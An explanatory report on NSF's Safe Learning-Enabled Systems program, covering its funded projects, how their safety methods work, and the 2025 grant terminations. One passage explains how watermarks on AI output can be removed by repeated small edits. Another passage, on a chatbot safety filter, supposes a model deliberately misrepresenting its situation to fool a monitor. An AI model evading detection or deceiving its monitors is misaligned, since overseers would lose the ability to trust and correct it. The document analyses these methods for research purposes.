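| Virginia Tech, UC Berkeley | Power systems in rare or unexpected events |
| Michigan, Arizona State, Ohio State | Safety guarantees for reinforcement learning |
| Penn | Reinforcement learning for robots, with precise safety constraints |
| Harvard | Theoretical guarantees and fail-safes for generative AI |
| Illinois, South Carolina | Autonomous systems that adapt to unexpected changes |
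| Penn, UC Berkeley | Connecting design before use with monitoring during use |
| Virginia | Stress tests for self-driving software |
| Nebraska–Lincoln, Augusta | Yes-or-no and numerical safety assessments of autonomous systems |
| UCLA, Illinois | Checking and enforcing limits on AI that generates sequences |

Only the Harvard and UCLA projects were mainly about generative AI, although ChatGPT had been out for almost a year when NSF announced the awards. Seven of the others were about robots, vehicles, power systems or other autonomous machines.

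### The second round and the end of the program

The Penn meeting is also the best guide to the second round. Its agenda, ASSET Center's *NSF Workshop on the Science of Safe AI*, lists 21 short talks by SLES investigators. Twelve of them fit first-round projects, and the remaining nine equal the number of awards NSF had planned for the second round.

| Universities | Subject |
|---|---|
| Purdue, George Mason | Testing and repairing self-driving software in near-collisions |
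| Georgia Tech, Cornell | Combining learning methods that use a model of the system with methods that do without one |
| New Hampshire | Robots that learn from people how to help older adults at home |
| Oregon State, UT Austin, UMass Amherst | Robots that behave in line with human norms |
| Utah | Guarantees for systems that learn what people want |
| Illinois | Editing the information stored in a model |
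| Illinois | Safety of neural networks that process graphs |
| Southern California | Safe systems of several interacting agents |
| Ohio State | Long-term safety where people and AI influence each other |

Award records confirm the first three. CPS-VO, an online hub for research on computer-controlled physical systems, lists the Purdue and Georgia Tech grants, both running from October 2024 to September 2027. The University of New Hampshire's *Learning Safe Policy from Human Demonstrations to Support Robot-Assisted Aging-in-Place* records an award of $1,499,417, just under the $1.5 million Synergy limit. The evidence for the other six is the meeting agenda and the investigators' slides. The list may also be incomplete, because Princeton's first-round project had no talk at the meeting and a second-round project could have been absent too.

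It is unclear how NSF divided the private money between the rounds. The first-round abstract for the Nebraska and Augusta project, as copied on the grant-search site FindGrants, credits a partnership with Open Philanthropy, but the second-round abstract in CPS-VO's *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches* does not. Two abstracts are weak evidence that NSF spent all $5 million of the private money on the first round, but if it did, that money covered nearly half of the round's grants.

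The January 2024 deadline was the last. The program's web page, NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, is now marked "Archived", with no reason given. The solicitation covered only two fiscal years, so the program would have lapsed under any administration unless NSF renewed it. The researchers who met at Penn seem to have hoped for more. Their report refers to the "first two iterations" of the call and argues for government funding on the grounds that companies find it hard to make money from safety and so give it lower priority. Archiving a program does not end its grants. For example, Arizona State University's *Safe Distributional-Reinforcement-Learning-Enabled Systems* gives an end date of September 2027 for a first-round award.

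### Was joint funding a good idea?

The program appealed to Open Philanthropy partly because NSF contributed three dollars for every dollar Open Philanthropy gave. The real gain was smaller if NSF would have funded some of the same projects through its core programs, where some of the work on robots and self-driving cars would have had a fair chance. The LessWrong announcement suggests that the dedicated program would not have existed without the private money.

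The partnership also reached researchers whom a private funder might have struggled to find. The two rounds supported teams at 25 universities, including several, such as Augusta and New Hampshire, that are not known for AI safety research. NSF grants also count heavily in tenure decisions, which makes safety a less risky subject for young professors to choose.

SLES was large by the standards of the field. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimates that the main funders spent $111.2 million on AI safety in 2024. It ranks SLES third at $10 million, behind Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another private grantmaker. That figure overstates NSF's contribution, because the estimate is meant to cover only research on the risks of advanced AI, and much of SLES was about robots and cars. Some of the $10 million may also have been Open Philanthropy's money.

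Critics had predicted this in 2022. Most SLES investigators came from control theory, formal methods (mathematical proof applied to software and hardware) or work on computer-controlled machines, according to *Science of Safe AI*. Many of these academics from neighboring fields kept working on the machines they already knew. But the four required sections made it hard to win a grant just by adding the word "safety" to an old proposal. These fields also have decades of experience in proving that a system will stay within limits. It is still unknown whether such proofs can be extended from drones to large language models.

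Some second-round projects were closer to what the critics wanted. *High-Confidence Guarantees for Safe Reward and Policy Learning Under Uncertainty* (Brown, 2025) presented the Utah project as work on the alignment problem, which is how to get AI systems to do what people intend. *No Bad Surprises* (Saisubramanian, Abbas and colleagues, 2025) aimed to reduce the gap between the norms designers expect a robot to follow and those it actually follows. The critics' worry about speed was also overdone, since NSF announced the first awards five months after the deadline.

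Another objection is that a private foundation, by offering $5 million, helped steer $15 million of public money toward a subject it had chosen for its own reasons. The donors were kept out of the review, but they had already influenced NSF's spending when it agreed to run the program. A wealthy donor with a worse idea could do the same. The distortion was small in this case, because $7.5 million a year is only about 1 percent of what NSF spends on AI, and the terms were public. The objection would be much stronger if NSF came to depend on donors for a large part of its AI research.

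Open Philanthropy took a risk by sending the money through NSF, because every SLES project was then subject to NSF's ordinary award conditions, including the clause on agency priorities. If Open Philanthropy had paid the universities directly, NSF could not have stopped those grants.

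## What the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems projects worked on and found

Any safety guarantee for a machine-learning system depends on assumptions about the conditions it will operate under, and most of the SLES projects dealt with cases where those assumptions fail. The Wisconsin team tried to detect unfamiliar conditions. The Penn researchers tried to quantify the remaining risk, and the Illinois and South Carolina team built a backup controller. The Virginia team used simulation to look for failures before they could happen on the road. Harvard and UCLA worked on generative models, where the assumptions are harder even to state.

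The results so far are uneven, partly because several projects are unfinished. The University of New Hampshire project on care robots, for example, runs until August 2028. Researchers also often use several grants to fund one paper, so it can be hard to tell which findings SLES paid for. The clearest experimental result comes from Virginia, in a paper with the same title as its award.

### Noticing the unfamiliar

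In *Foundations of Safety-Aware Learning in the Wild*, Li and Zhu (2025) illustrated the Wisconsin project with a video of a Tesla that nearly ran into a train. In their example, a model trained on driving images encounters a kind of object that was not in its training data, labels it a billboard with 95 percent confidence, and treats the road as safe.

The misplaced confidence comes from how classifiers compute probabilities. The model gives a raw score to each class it was trained to recognize, takes the exponential of each score, and divides each result by their total. The probabilities for those classes therefore always add up to 1, which leaves no probability for "none of these". Suppose the classes are car, pedestrian and billboard, with scores of 0, 0 and 3.64. The exponentials are 1, 1 and about 38, so "billboard" gets 38/40, or 95 percent. Scores of 6, 6 and 9.64 also give 95 percent,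 because only the gaps between scores matter.

One common remedy is to use the overall size of the scores, which the division removes. A measure of this size, the logarithm of the summed exponentials, is about 3.7 in the first case and 9.7 in the second. If familiar images usually produce values near 10, a value of 3.7 suggests that the image may be unfamiliar, even though the computed confidence is the same in both cases.

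Someone still has to choose the detector's cut-off. If it accepts 95 percent of familiar images, it raises a false alarm on the other 5 percent. For a camera that takes ten pictures a second, that averages one false alarm every two seconds, too often for a car to brake each time. A more lenient cut-off produces fewer false alarms but misses more unfamiliar objects, such as trains. The misses are also hard to measure, because researchers can test a detector only on the unfamiliar objects they thought to collect. A good score on those is weak evidence that it will catch other kinds.

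NSF said the project aimed to protect systems in increasingly changeable surroundings. The method isn't specific to cars, and Li and Zhu's presentation also covered language models that can process images.

### Guarantees from past errors

One of the two Penn projects uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that calculates a safety margin from a model's past errors, with a known chance that the margin is too small. The method works with any model.

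Take the delivery drone that must stay two meters away from people. Its designers fly it past a person 99 times, measure the true distance with a separate instrument, and record how far the drone's network overestimated it each time. These 99 errors are the calibration scores. The designers will accept an error rate of 10 percent, so they sort the scores from smallest to largest and pick the one in position

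*k* = (99 + 1) × (1 − 0.10) = 90.

If the answer is not a whole number, they round it up. For example, if the 90th smallest score is 0.4 meters, the drone keeps an estimated distance of at least 2.4 meters.

The guarantee follows from a counting argument. If the next flight takes place under the same conditions as the other 99, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The error is within the threshold if its rank is 90 or lower, which has a probability of 90 percent. Ties can only raise that probability, so a new case from the same distribution falls within the threshold at least 90 percent of the time. This holds regardless of the network's quality, though a bad network produces large errors and therefore a wide margin.

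This 90 percent is an average over both the sets of 99 flights the designers might have recorded and the people the drone meets. A team that happens to record easy flights will set its threshold too low, though with 99 scores the true figure is typically within about three percentage points of 90. If a fifth of the people are children, the margin could be enough for 99 percent of adults but only 54 percent of children and still meet the guarantee.

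If a drone passes ten people, the margin must hold all ten times. If the errors are independent, the chance of that is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. The designers can avoid this by recording only the worst error from each calibration flight, so the guarantee covers a whole flight.

The guarantee fails under distribution shift. Suppose fog doubles every error. The 0.4-meter margin is then enough only for flights whose error in clear weather would have been 0.2 meters or less, which might be 60 percent of them. The calculation would still give 90 percent, so the designers could not use it to detect the drop.

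Reinforcement learning causes distribution shift by itself. As the drone learns, it flies along different paths and meets people at different angles, so the errors recorded under its old behavior may not apply. *L1-DRAC* (Gahlawat, Karumanchi and Hovakimyan, 2025) lists this gap between the behavior that produced the training data and the behavior that engineers deploy among the main sources of shift, along with differences between a simulator and the real world. Engineers can recalibrate after each round of learning or limit how much each round may change the behavior, but both slow the learning.

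Mallon gives the full title of this Penn project as "Specification-guided Perception-enabled Conformal Safe Reinforcement Learning". A specification is an explicit statement of the task, such as "reach the door and never come within two meters of a person". Engineers more often give a learning system one reward number that combines speed, safety and other goals, so the system may trade some safety for speed.

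Nikolai Matni, who led Penn's other project, divided the problems a robot may meet into those that designers can foresee and those they can't, according to Mallon. Designers prepare the robot for foreseeable problems by training it in many varied or deliberately difficult simulations. Once in use, the robot should recognize situations outside its training, balance caution against learning more, and send the new data back to the designers. Matni also wanted a theory of which data matter most for safety. For example, a four-legged robot learns much more from one slip on a patch of oil than from hours of walking on flat ground.

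Matni's team planned to test all this on a four-legged robot in a search-and-rescue exercise. "I'm okay with losing a few robots," Matni said. Such losses are reasonable in a laboratory, but a method that learns from its accidents is harder to justify for passenger cars. By February 2025 his team had a result on the design side, which he presented at the Penn meeting of SLES investigators under the title "Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Controlling an Unknown System", according to the ASSET Center. Domain randomization means training in simulations whose physical properties vary at random, and a sample-efficient method needs relatively little data.

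### A simple controller behind a learned one

Detecting a problem helps only if the machine can then respond safely. The Illinois and South Carolina project started from the Simplex architecture, which engineers first proposed for testing new and complex controllers on safety-critical machines, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). It combines a high-performance controller with no guarantee, a simpler one that engineers trust, and a monitor that switches between them. Engineers must design the switching rule separately for each machine.

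*DeSimplex* (Hovakimyan, Wang and Wang, 2025) extended this to the whole chain from perception through planning to control. It has a learned chain that uses data from every sensor and a verified chain that uses only the reliable ones. When the verified chain takes over, the learned one keeps collecting data and learning, which gives it time to recover.

The monitor has to switch to the backup while the backup can still prevent an accident. Suppose a drone flies toward a person at 10 meters per second, its backup can slow it by 5 meters per second every second, and switching takes 0.2 seconds. The drone covers 2 meters during the switch and 10 more while braking, and it must stop 2 meters short of the person. The monitor therefore has to switch at least 14 meters away. If the backup brakes half as hard, the distance is 24 meters. A better backup lets the learned controller stay in control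 longer, so Hovakimyan and colleagues base the boundary, which they call a safety tube, on what the backup can do.

The verified planner also allows for the worst case. If the person might run toward the drone at 3 meters per second, the drone needs another 6.6 meters, because stopping takes 2.2 seconds in all. People rarely do this, so the extra distance usually only slows deliveries.

In 2023, Tucker said in the University of Illinois's announcement that the team hoped to experiment with electric cars and quadrotors by the third year. By February 2025, the team had listed seven published or accepted papers on supporting problems, such as quadrotor flight in strong wind and overconfidence in three-dimensional maps. The paper on safety tubes was still in preparation.

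Engineers verify the backup using a mathematical model of the drone, but the real drone may carry a heavier parcel or have a worn propeller. Gahlawat and colleagues designed a controller that compensates for such differences and limits how far the real drone's behavior can drift from the model's. They measure drift by the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the average distance you would have to move the probability in one distribution to turn it into another. One version of this measure averages squared distances. If the controller keeps that version within 0.1 meters, the average squared deviation is at most 0.01 square meters, so the drone is a meter or more from the position the model predicts at most 1 percent of the time.

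Hakobyan, Nazarians and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Planning with L1 Adaptive Control*, used this bound to plan safe routes. The planner adds the controller's bound, ρₓ, to a second bound, ρ_z, for uncertainty about obstacles. It then accepts a route only if

P(collision) ≤ β for every distribution within ρₓ + ρ_z of the predicted one,

where β is the collision risk that the designers will tolerate at each step. The two bounds come from different places. Sensors can take many readings of the obstacles, which gives the planner a sample to work from. But at any moment the drone has only one position of its own, so it can't estimate the spread of its possible positions by sampling. The mathematics of the controller has to supply that figure.

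The proof has three important restrictions. It covers the moments when the planner updates its route but not the time in between, although Hakobyan and colleagues suggest widening the margin to cover the gaps. It applies to each step separately, so the risk over a long trip can be much larger than β. It also assumes that obstacles don't react to the vehicle, which isn't true of cyclists, for example. The tests were numerical, although an older form of the controller has flown on a NASA model aircraft and a Learjet. The paper lists five NSF grants by number, along with US Air Force and Armenian funding, so SLES paid for at most part of it.

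### Crashing a car on purpose

Kulkarni, Zhang and Behl (2024) looked for failures instead of trying to prove safety. In *CRASH*, they trained one simulated car to hit another. Rare failures are hard to find on real roads because a car may have to drive a very long way before one occurs. An attacking car that learns from its successes can find them much faster.

The experiment uses a two-lane highway with one attacking car and one car under test, which start in any of eight relative positions. The attacker is trained by reinforcement learning. When it earned a reward only for collisions, it quickly learned to speed up and ram the other car from behind. It learned slowly when it had to handle all eight starting positions, because most of its attempts ended without a collision and gave it nothing to learn from. The Virginia team solved this problem by adding smaller rewards for closing in on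 the other car. The trained attacker caused a crash in 97 percent of runs against a car that followed fixed driving rules, and in 90 percent against a car that had learned to drive.

The team then retrained the learned driver to avoid the attacker, retrained the attacker to beat the new driver, and repeated this for five cycles. When each side used the obvious method of training only against its latest opponent, the driver got worse at avoiding earlier attackers. After five cycles, it crashed in 20 percent of runs against the newest attacker and in about 60 percent against each of the four older ones.

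Training against a random mix of all the earlier attackers worked better. The driver's average crash rate fell from 64 to 38 percent. That is a drop of about two-fifths, though Kulkarni and colleagues report it as 26 percent, which is the difference in percentage points. The improvement wasn't steady, and the driver from the fourth cycle had a lower crash rate, 33 percent. With a third method, which chose stronger attackers more often, the crash rate rose slightly, from 56 to 58 percent. These comparisons are rough because each method produced its own set of attackers.

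A driver that crashes in 38 percent of runs isn't safe, though some of these crashes may have been unavoidable. The experiment counts every collision, including those in which the attacker rams a tested car that was not at fault. The team plans to focus on crashes that are clearly the tested car's fault. The experiment also gave both cars perfect knowledge of each other's position and speed, which removes the perception errors that the Wisconsin project studied.

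When NSF announced the award, it said the project would use rare but realistic scenarios and make sure that failures did not happen again. The 2024 paper is an early step toward that, showing that an automated attacker can find failures and that a varied set of opponents reduces forgetting. But cars that chase other cars are not realistic traffic, and many of the failures recurred.

### Watermarks and proofs for generative models

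Harvard's project studied checks and fail-safes for systems such as ChatGPT, and found a basic weakness in one popular check, watermarking. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that lets a company recognize text or images made by its model. Hanlin Zhang presented the result at the Penn meeting as "The Impossibility of Strong Watermarking", according to the ASSET Center. A strong watermark is one that nobody can remove without making the output worse.

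To remove a watermark, an attacker needs a way to make small random changes, such as rewording a sentence, and a way to judge whether the result is still as good. The attacker makes a change, keeps it if the quality hasn't dropped, and repeats this many times. The text gradually becomes something like a random choice from all the good answers to the same question. A usable watermark can only be present in very few of those answers, or its detector would constantly flag text that people wrote. After enough changes, the watermark is therefore almost certainly gone, even if the attacker doesn't know how it works.

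The argument holds only if small changes can lead from one good answer to most of the others, which may not be true of every kind of output. Watermarks can still identify text that people copy without disguising it, but the argument shows that they can't be relied on against someone determined to evade them. A regulator or company can use that finding without access to the latest model.

UCLA and Illinois set out to verify and enforce limits on AI that generates sequences, such as text. Verification here means proving something about a network's output for every input in a given range. A basic method calculates the range of possible values at each unit in the network. For example, if a unit doubles its first input and subtracts its second, and those inputs lie between 0.9 and 1.1 and between 0.4 and 0.6, the result must lie between 1.2 and 1.8. Repeating this for every unit gives a range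 for the final output. If every value in that range is safe, the network's output is safe for every input in the original range.

The ranges tend to grow too wide to be useful. Suppose two units both pass on the same number, which is somewhere between 0 and 1, and a third subtracts one from the other. The answer is always 0, but a method that tracks each range separately gives a range of −1 to 1. These overestimates build up in a network with many layers. Better methods also track how the units are related, but they require much more computation.

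Text generation adds another difficulty, because each word the model produces becomes part of its next input. A model that chooses from 50,000 words can produce about 10⁴⁷ different sequences of ten words. A program can block a forbidden word by giving it zero probability, but most harmful text contains no forbidden words. According to *Science of Safe AI*, participants in the Penn meeting considered formal bounds on neural networks attractive but thought strong bounds were difficult to achieve for language models.

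### What investigators meant by "safe" and "guaranteed"

By February 2025, SLES investigators were working with several ideas of safety and several kinds of guarantee, and their meeting at Penn was partly meant to clarify them.

The participants distinguished three senses of safety. The most familiar concerns the state of the system, for example that a quadrotor doesn't hit the ceiling or a car never exceeds the speed limit. A system can also be safe with respect to adversaries, if it keeps working when someone tries to make it fail. The third sense requires that the system can communicate what it will do and where its limits are to the people who deal with it. A model that gives the right answer for the wrong reasons is unsafe in this third sense.

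These senses can conflict. A drone that always stays two meters away may still frighten people if it darts around them, and flying more predictably might make it easier to attack. The participants agreed that context also matters. A robot that spills water is a nuisance in a laboratory, but the spill could cause a serious injury in the home of someone who needs help walking. A bad driving decision does more harm when a whole fleet of cars makes it than when one driver does.

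The participants also compared the ways of showing that a system is safe:

| Kind of assurance | What it provides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case | Proof that the system is safe in every case the assumptions allow | Rarely practical for large networks |
| Probabilistic | Safety with a stated probability | Can miss rare events, and fails under distribution shift |
| Runtime | Checks, and sometimes corrections, during use | The correct answer is often unknown at the time |

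Worst-case proofs have worked for small networks with precise tasks, such as a well-known set designed to keep unmanned aircraft from colliding with other planes. Conformal prediction is a probabilistic method. Simplex provides runtime assurance, but its backup needs a stronger guarantee. Testing, as in CRASH, can find failures but can't prove that none remain.

Real systems need to combine these methods, which is difficult. A proof about a car's braking software may assume that the software always receives the correct locations of pedestrians, but the network that detects them is right only with some probability. Some participants also worried that seeking strict guarantees by planning for exaggerated worst cases would make systems so cautious that they became less safe. For example, a car that brakes hard for every plastic bag is more likely to be hit from behind.

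The meeting's report gives no figures to support its claim that industry neglects safety because it is hard to make money from it, and the claim is too broad. A carmaker has strong commercial reasons to avoid accidents. Kulkarni and colleagues mention the self-driving company Cruise, which lost its operating license after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. AI companies have also developed their own safety methods, such as Anthropic's constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow a written set of principles.

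The argument is more convincing for basic methods that anyone can use. A company that proves a better theorem about conformal prediction pays for all of the work, while its competitors get much of the benefit. A company that sells watermarks also has little reason to publish a result like Harvard's. Public funding makes sense for this kind of work even if companies spend a lot on the safety of their own products.

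### Did the program help with frontier language models?

Some people in AI safety had feared that NSF money would mostly support researchers in neighboring fields, and that is largely what happened. The investigators came mainly from control theory and related subjects, and 13 of the 21 short talks they gave at Penn were from projects on robots, vehicles, power systems or other control problems. Only two talks were mainly about generative models, or three counting one on editing the information stored in a model.

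The applications were also physical. Lindemann (2025), in *A Neurosymbolic Approach for Safe Multi-Agent Systems*, named driving, warehouses, wildfire prevention and earthquake recovery. The University of New Hampshire's care robot sets the breakfast table and turns off the stove. Its team noted that training a robot to copy people does not teach it what is safe, and used hand-written planning rules to decide which task comes next. This work is useful because robots and cars can already injure people, but it does little about the catastrophes that worry the program's critics.

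The mismatch arose partly because the program's rules excluded research on defending systems against jailbreaks. The organizers of the Penn meeting also saw the gap and invited researchers who work on large language models. The resulting agenda covers AI agents and models that reason at length. NSF's 2026 AI Forge program, on interpretability, control and robustness, is closer to what the critics wanted.

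Defenders of the program can reply that its methods will carry over to other kinds of AI. *Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) works out how this could happen for chatbots. Both researchers took part in the Penn meeting, though their paper is separate work. In their example, a child asks a chatbot how to make popcorn, and the chatbot says to put the corn in a bowl, which is fine on its own. A few messages later, the child puts a metal bowl in the microwave. A filter that checks one message at a time would find the danger too late, but one that looks ahead would have changed "a bowl" to "a microwave-safe bowl".

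Control engineers face the same problem with a car that approaches a traffic jam, because accelerating is harmless for a moment and then makes a crash unavoidable. Bajcsy and Fisac adapted their solution, which treats the interaction as a game against the most unhelpful person imaginable. Let *z* be the chatbot's internal picture of the conversation, and let *ℓ*(*z*) measure how far the situation is from harm, with negative values meaning that harm has occurred. The value of the current situation is

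*V*(*z*) = max over the AI's strategies, min over the person's behavior, of the lowest *ℓ* ever reached.

If *V* is zero or more, the chatbot can avoid harm whatever the person does, within the range of behavior that the designers consider plausible. The filter allows the chatbot's answer as long as a cautious fallback could still keep the conversation safe afterward, and otherwise replaces it. This applies the Simplex design to words instead of steering commands. Bajcsy and Fisac proved that the filter keeps the conversation safe if it starts in a safe state and the monitor evaluates the fallback correctly.

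The proof is valid, but its assumptions are much harder to satisfy for a chatbot than for a drone. "Safe" here means safe according to the chatbot's own picture of the world. If that picture omits the danger of putting metal in a microwave, a fire can start even when the filter works as designed. For the drone, engineers can measure the distance to a person with a separate instrument and calculate the braking distance from physics, but nobody has an equation for what a child will do after reading a message. Bajcsy and Fisac expect systems like the chatbot to offer only statistical assurances for the foreseeable future. They presented the filter as a research plan and reported no experiment.

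The fallback is another weak point. Simplex works because the backup is simpler than the learned controller and engineers can verify it. Bajcsy and Fisac suggest training the chatbot's fallback with machine learning, so it may have the same kinds of faults as the model it is supposed to correct. Refusing to answer is a simple alternative that works for many dangerous questions, but it is less suitable for an AI agent halfway through moving a company's records, because stopping can also do damage. If a model misrepresents its situation on purpose, a monitor that relies on the model's internal picture may be the easiest part to fool.

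Other methods need less adaptation. Conformal prediction doesn't depend on a model's internals, so engineers can apply it to a language model as easily as to a drone, provided they can score the model's errors. They might use it to decide when a medical chatbot should pass a question to a doctor. It is weak under distribution shift, when inputs differ from the data used for calibration, so engineers would have to recalibrate often as people found new uses for chatbots. Detectors for unfamiliar inputs have a similar advantage and weakness. CRASH's lesson about keeping old attackers in training could also apply to language models that train against automated attempts to make them misbehave, although the Virginia team tested it only on cars.

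The critics were therefore right about what most of the projects studied, but they underestimated how general some of the methods are. The methods that transfer most easily estimate risk or monitor for problems. The methods with the strongest guarantees depend on physics, a short list of possible failures and a backup that engineers can check, none of which is available for frontier language models.

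## The grant terminations and suspensions of 2025 and the court cases

Most SLES projects had at least a year left to run when NSF began ending grants in April 2025. In April and May, the agency ended grants whose subjects the new administration objected to, mostly in education and the social sciences. It also cut funding to two universities because of the administration's disputes with them, ending nearly 200 grants at Harvard in May and suspending 280 at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) at the end of July. A project on neural network verification was unlikely to lose its grant because of its subject, but it could still lose funding if it was at Harvard or UCLA.

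### The search by topic

In October 2024, before the terminations began, Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate committee that oversees NSF, published a list of 3,483 grants that he said promoted diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) or neo-Marxist ideas about class struggle. Schwartz (2025) reports in *National Science Foundation Cancels More Than 400 STEM Grants* that the news organization ProPublica found that many of them had nothing to do with DEI. Research on plant biodiversity, for example, seems to have been listed because it contained the word "diversity".

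In January 2025 the new administration tried to freeze payments on existing NSF grants. Miller and Zimmer reported in *National Science Foundation terminates hundreds of active research awards* that a court lifted the freeze with a temporary restraining order, which also barred NSF from terminating active grants to comply with the President's executive orders. In February, NSF reviewed its awards for words related to DEI. Officials from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting office then run by Elon Musk, arrived at the agency on April 14. NSF made its first mass terminations four days later, on Good Friday.

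People familiar with the agency described DOGE as the driving force behind the cancellations, according to Nextgov/FCW's *NSF cancels over 400 grants covering disinformation, deepfakes and STEM education*. Normally a program officer reviews a doubtful grant and the grants office makes the decision. The staff union said the officers responsible for these grants could not see how the decisions were made. NSF declined to comment.

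On the day of the first terminations, NSF's director, Sethuraman Panchanathan, published a statement of priorities. It said that efforts to bring more people into science had to be open to all Americans, and that research whose impact was limited to groups defined by a protected characteristic, such as race, no longer fit NSF's priorities. NSF also announced that it would not support research on combating misinformation if that research could be used to infringe protected speech. The statement also had a legal purpose, because NSF was relying on the agency-priorities clause in its grant conditions to terminate the grants. NSF maintained that the terminations did not violate the restraining order, but would not explain why.

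Panchanathan resigned on April 24. The next day, NSF terminated 701 grants on top of the 406 from the first wave, according to the log in UCLA's *2025 Federal Administration Transition* (2025).

According to Schwartz, slightly more than half of the grants NSF terminated in April were on Cruz's list. That is 550 to 600 grants, or about one in six of the 3,483 on the list. NSF therefore also terminated some 500 grants that were not on it.

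NSF denied having a list of words for researchers to avoid. Eric Wustrow, an engineering professor at the University of Colorado Boulder who lost a grant, asked in IBJ's *Federal science cuts roil university labs, targeting bird feeder research*, "Did they just Ctrl+f for certain words, ignoring context?" Federal agencies later admitted to screening University of California grants for keywords related to diversity, gender, vaccine hesitancy and COVID-19, and terminating over a thousand of them, according to *White House admits it used keywords to kill billions worth of California* (Zinshteyn, 2026). Some of those keywords fit medical research better than anything NSF funds, so the admission does not prove how NSF chose which grants to terminate. Together with the February review, though, it makes a keyword search the most likely explanation.

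A keyword search can flag the wrong grants if the text it searches is inaccurate. In *I'm yet another victim of the Trump administration's incompetence*, Crease describes losing a grant on relations between laboratories and their communities. He then looked himself up in NSF's public database and found another project's abstract under his grant. If officials relied on that entry, they ended his project because of a description of someone else's.

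### Computing's share, and some AI projects

The most detailed record of the cuts is Grant Witness, a database started by Noam Ross, who directs the nonprofit rOpenSci, and Scott Delaney, an epidemiologist at Harvard. They combine government data with reports from researchers. Grant Witness' undated *NSF Summary* table lists 85 terminated grants from NSF's computing directorate, CISE, with a full value of $44.6 million. The table's total is 1,043 grants and $616 million, which suggests that it dates from soon after the April waves. Computing made up about 8 percent of the terminated grants and 7 percent of their value, less than its 11 percent share of NSF's budget. The STEM Education directorate lost 417 grants worth $323 million.

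Many of the computing grants probably drew attention because of the people they were meant to help. In *An Analysis of Funding Patterns, Directorates, and Geographic Distribution*, Tarar, Zhou and Elzamzami (2025) used keywords to classify 57 percent of terminated computing grants as DEI-focused, compared with 81 percent in STEM Education and 68 percent overall. Their data run through July and appear to include the UCLA suspensions, which were made regardless of topic, so the computing figure for the April and May cuts alone was probably higher.

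Some projects about AI lost their funding. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado Boulder, had a grant to improve public understanding of AI and correct misconceptions about it. NSF ended it more than a year early without an official explanation. "This is the one that I thought was totally safe," she told Miller and Zimmer. She suspected that NSF ended the grant because its abstract contained the word "misinformation."

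Another computer scientist was studying how AI tools could reduce bias in medical information. Other researchers were trying to help people recognize deepfakes, which are realistic images, recordings or videos made with AI. The first wave also included grants for protecting cyber-physical systems, or computer-controlled machines, according to Nextgov/FCW.

The medical project resembles the work that NSF and Amazon had funded in the fairness program. The literacy and deepfake projects aimed to help people cope with existing AI. Only the cyber-physical grants are close to the subject of SLES, and they seem to have been about security, which SLES excluded. The search by topic therefore cut funding for trustworthy AI in the broad sense but, judging by these examples, largely missed research on safe AI.

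### The administration's reasons and the researchers' replies

NSF argued that it must spend taxpayers' money efficiently and that it has always set its priorities within the policies of Congress and the administration. It also argued that public money should not favor some groups of Americans over others or support research that could help to suppress lawful opinions. DOGE called the first 402 grants "wasteful DEI grants".

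The concern about speech is reasonable in some cases, because software that labels posts as false could be used for censorship, whatever its designers intended. But the concern applies poorly to several of the cancelled projects. Wustrow was studying ways around internet censorship in countries such as China and Iran. Drew Margolin of Cornell University wanted to help people respond to harassment and misinformation themselves, without content moderators or government regulators. Fiesler's subject, AI literacy, was a priority of the administration's education department.

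Researchers responded to the objection to DEI by pointing out that NSF had asked for this work under its broader impacts criterion. Congress has also required the agency since the 1980s to help underrepresented groups enter science. Ashley Dayer of Virginia Tech lost a grant on bird feeders in which "diversity" referred only to birds, but her project also tried to involve more disabled people and people of color to meet NSF's requirement. She had expected, at worst, to be told to drop that part.

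NSF replied that it would keep running programs required by law as long as their projects excluded nobody. That rule is workable for new proposals, but it is a much weaker reason for stopping a project halfway, because NSF loses most of what it has already paid for and the staff lose their jobs. *Researchers Scramble Following NSF Grant Cuts* (Zhang, 2025) reports that a George Mason University laboratory that studied how to interest students in quantum technology had to lay off three postdocs before they started. Quantum research was, and still is, one of the administration's priorities.

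### Harvard and UCLA

The administration accused Harvard of tolerating antisemitism and demanded changes to its governance, hiring and admissions. Harvard refused in April 2025, and in May federal agencies ended most of its research grants. More than 100 researchers received termination notices on one Thursday, according to *Scores of Researchers Receive Termination Notices After Federal Government Cuts Most Grants*. Nearly 200 of the terminated grants came from NSF, according to AERA's *NSF Continues Grant Terminations* (2025). NSF had given Harvard $56 million in 2024, The Harvard Crimson reported.

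At the end of July, the administration stopped nearly $600 million in UCLA's research grants from several agencies. It wanted the university to adopt its positions on DEI, gender identity and campus protests, according to AAUP's *Federal Court Blocks Trump Effort to Pressure UC System into Political Compliance*. NSF suspended 280 of its grants to UCLA. Researchers had to stop spending immediately, and the university had 30 days to submit a financial report on each grant.

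*NSF Grant Suspensions at UCLA total $90M lost in value* (Shan, 2025) reports that the suspended NSF grants had a full value of $179 million, of which $90 million was unspent. Its tables add up to only $170 million. The difference is almost exactly the value of seven UCLA grants that NSF had terminated earlier in the year, so the $179 million probably includes them.

The UCLA suspensions affected computing much more than the search by topic did. CISE had made 65 of the 280 suspended grants (23 percent), worth $32.5 million (19 percent of the value in the tables). These included six each from Robust Intelligence and Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace, two programs that fund much of NSF's work on trustworthy AI. Across all fields, 38 of the suspended grants were CAREER awards for young professors. Another 83 belonged to projects shared with other institutions, so the suspensions also disrupted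 work elsewhere.

Well over half of California's 477 disrupted grants were at UCLA, where NSF had disrupted grants regardless of topic. This is a simpler explanation for the state's low share of DEI-focused grants than the broader contraction of research that Tarar and colleagues suggested. They found that 45 percent of disrupted grants in California were DEI-focused, compared with 72 percent in Massachusetts and 78 percent in Texas.

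### Why the published totals differ

Published figures for the cuts range from $233 million to $1.4 billion. They come from different weeks, and some are the full value of the grants while others are the unspent balance.

After the first wave, DOGE announced 402 terminations and savings of $233 million but did not state how much NSF had already paid out. Nextgov/FCW obtained a spreadsheet with about 430 grants worth around $328 million. The roughly 28 additional grants cannot explain the $95 million difference, because they would have to average $3.4 million each. More likely, the two totals measure different things, and DOGE may have subtracted some of the money already spent.

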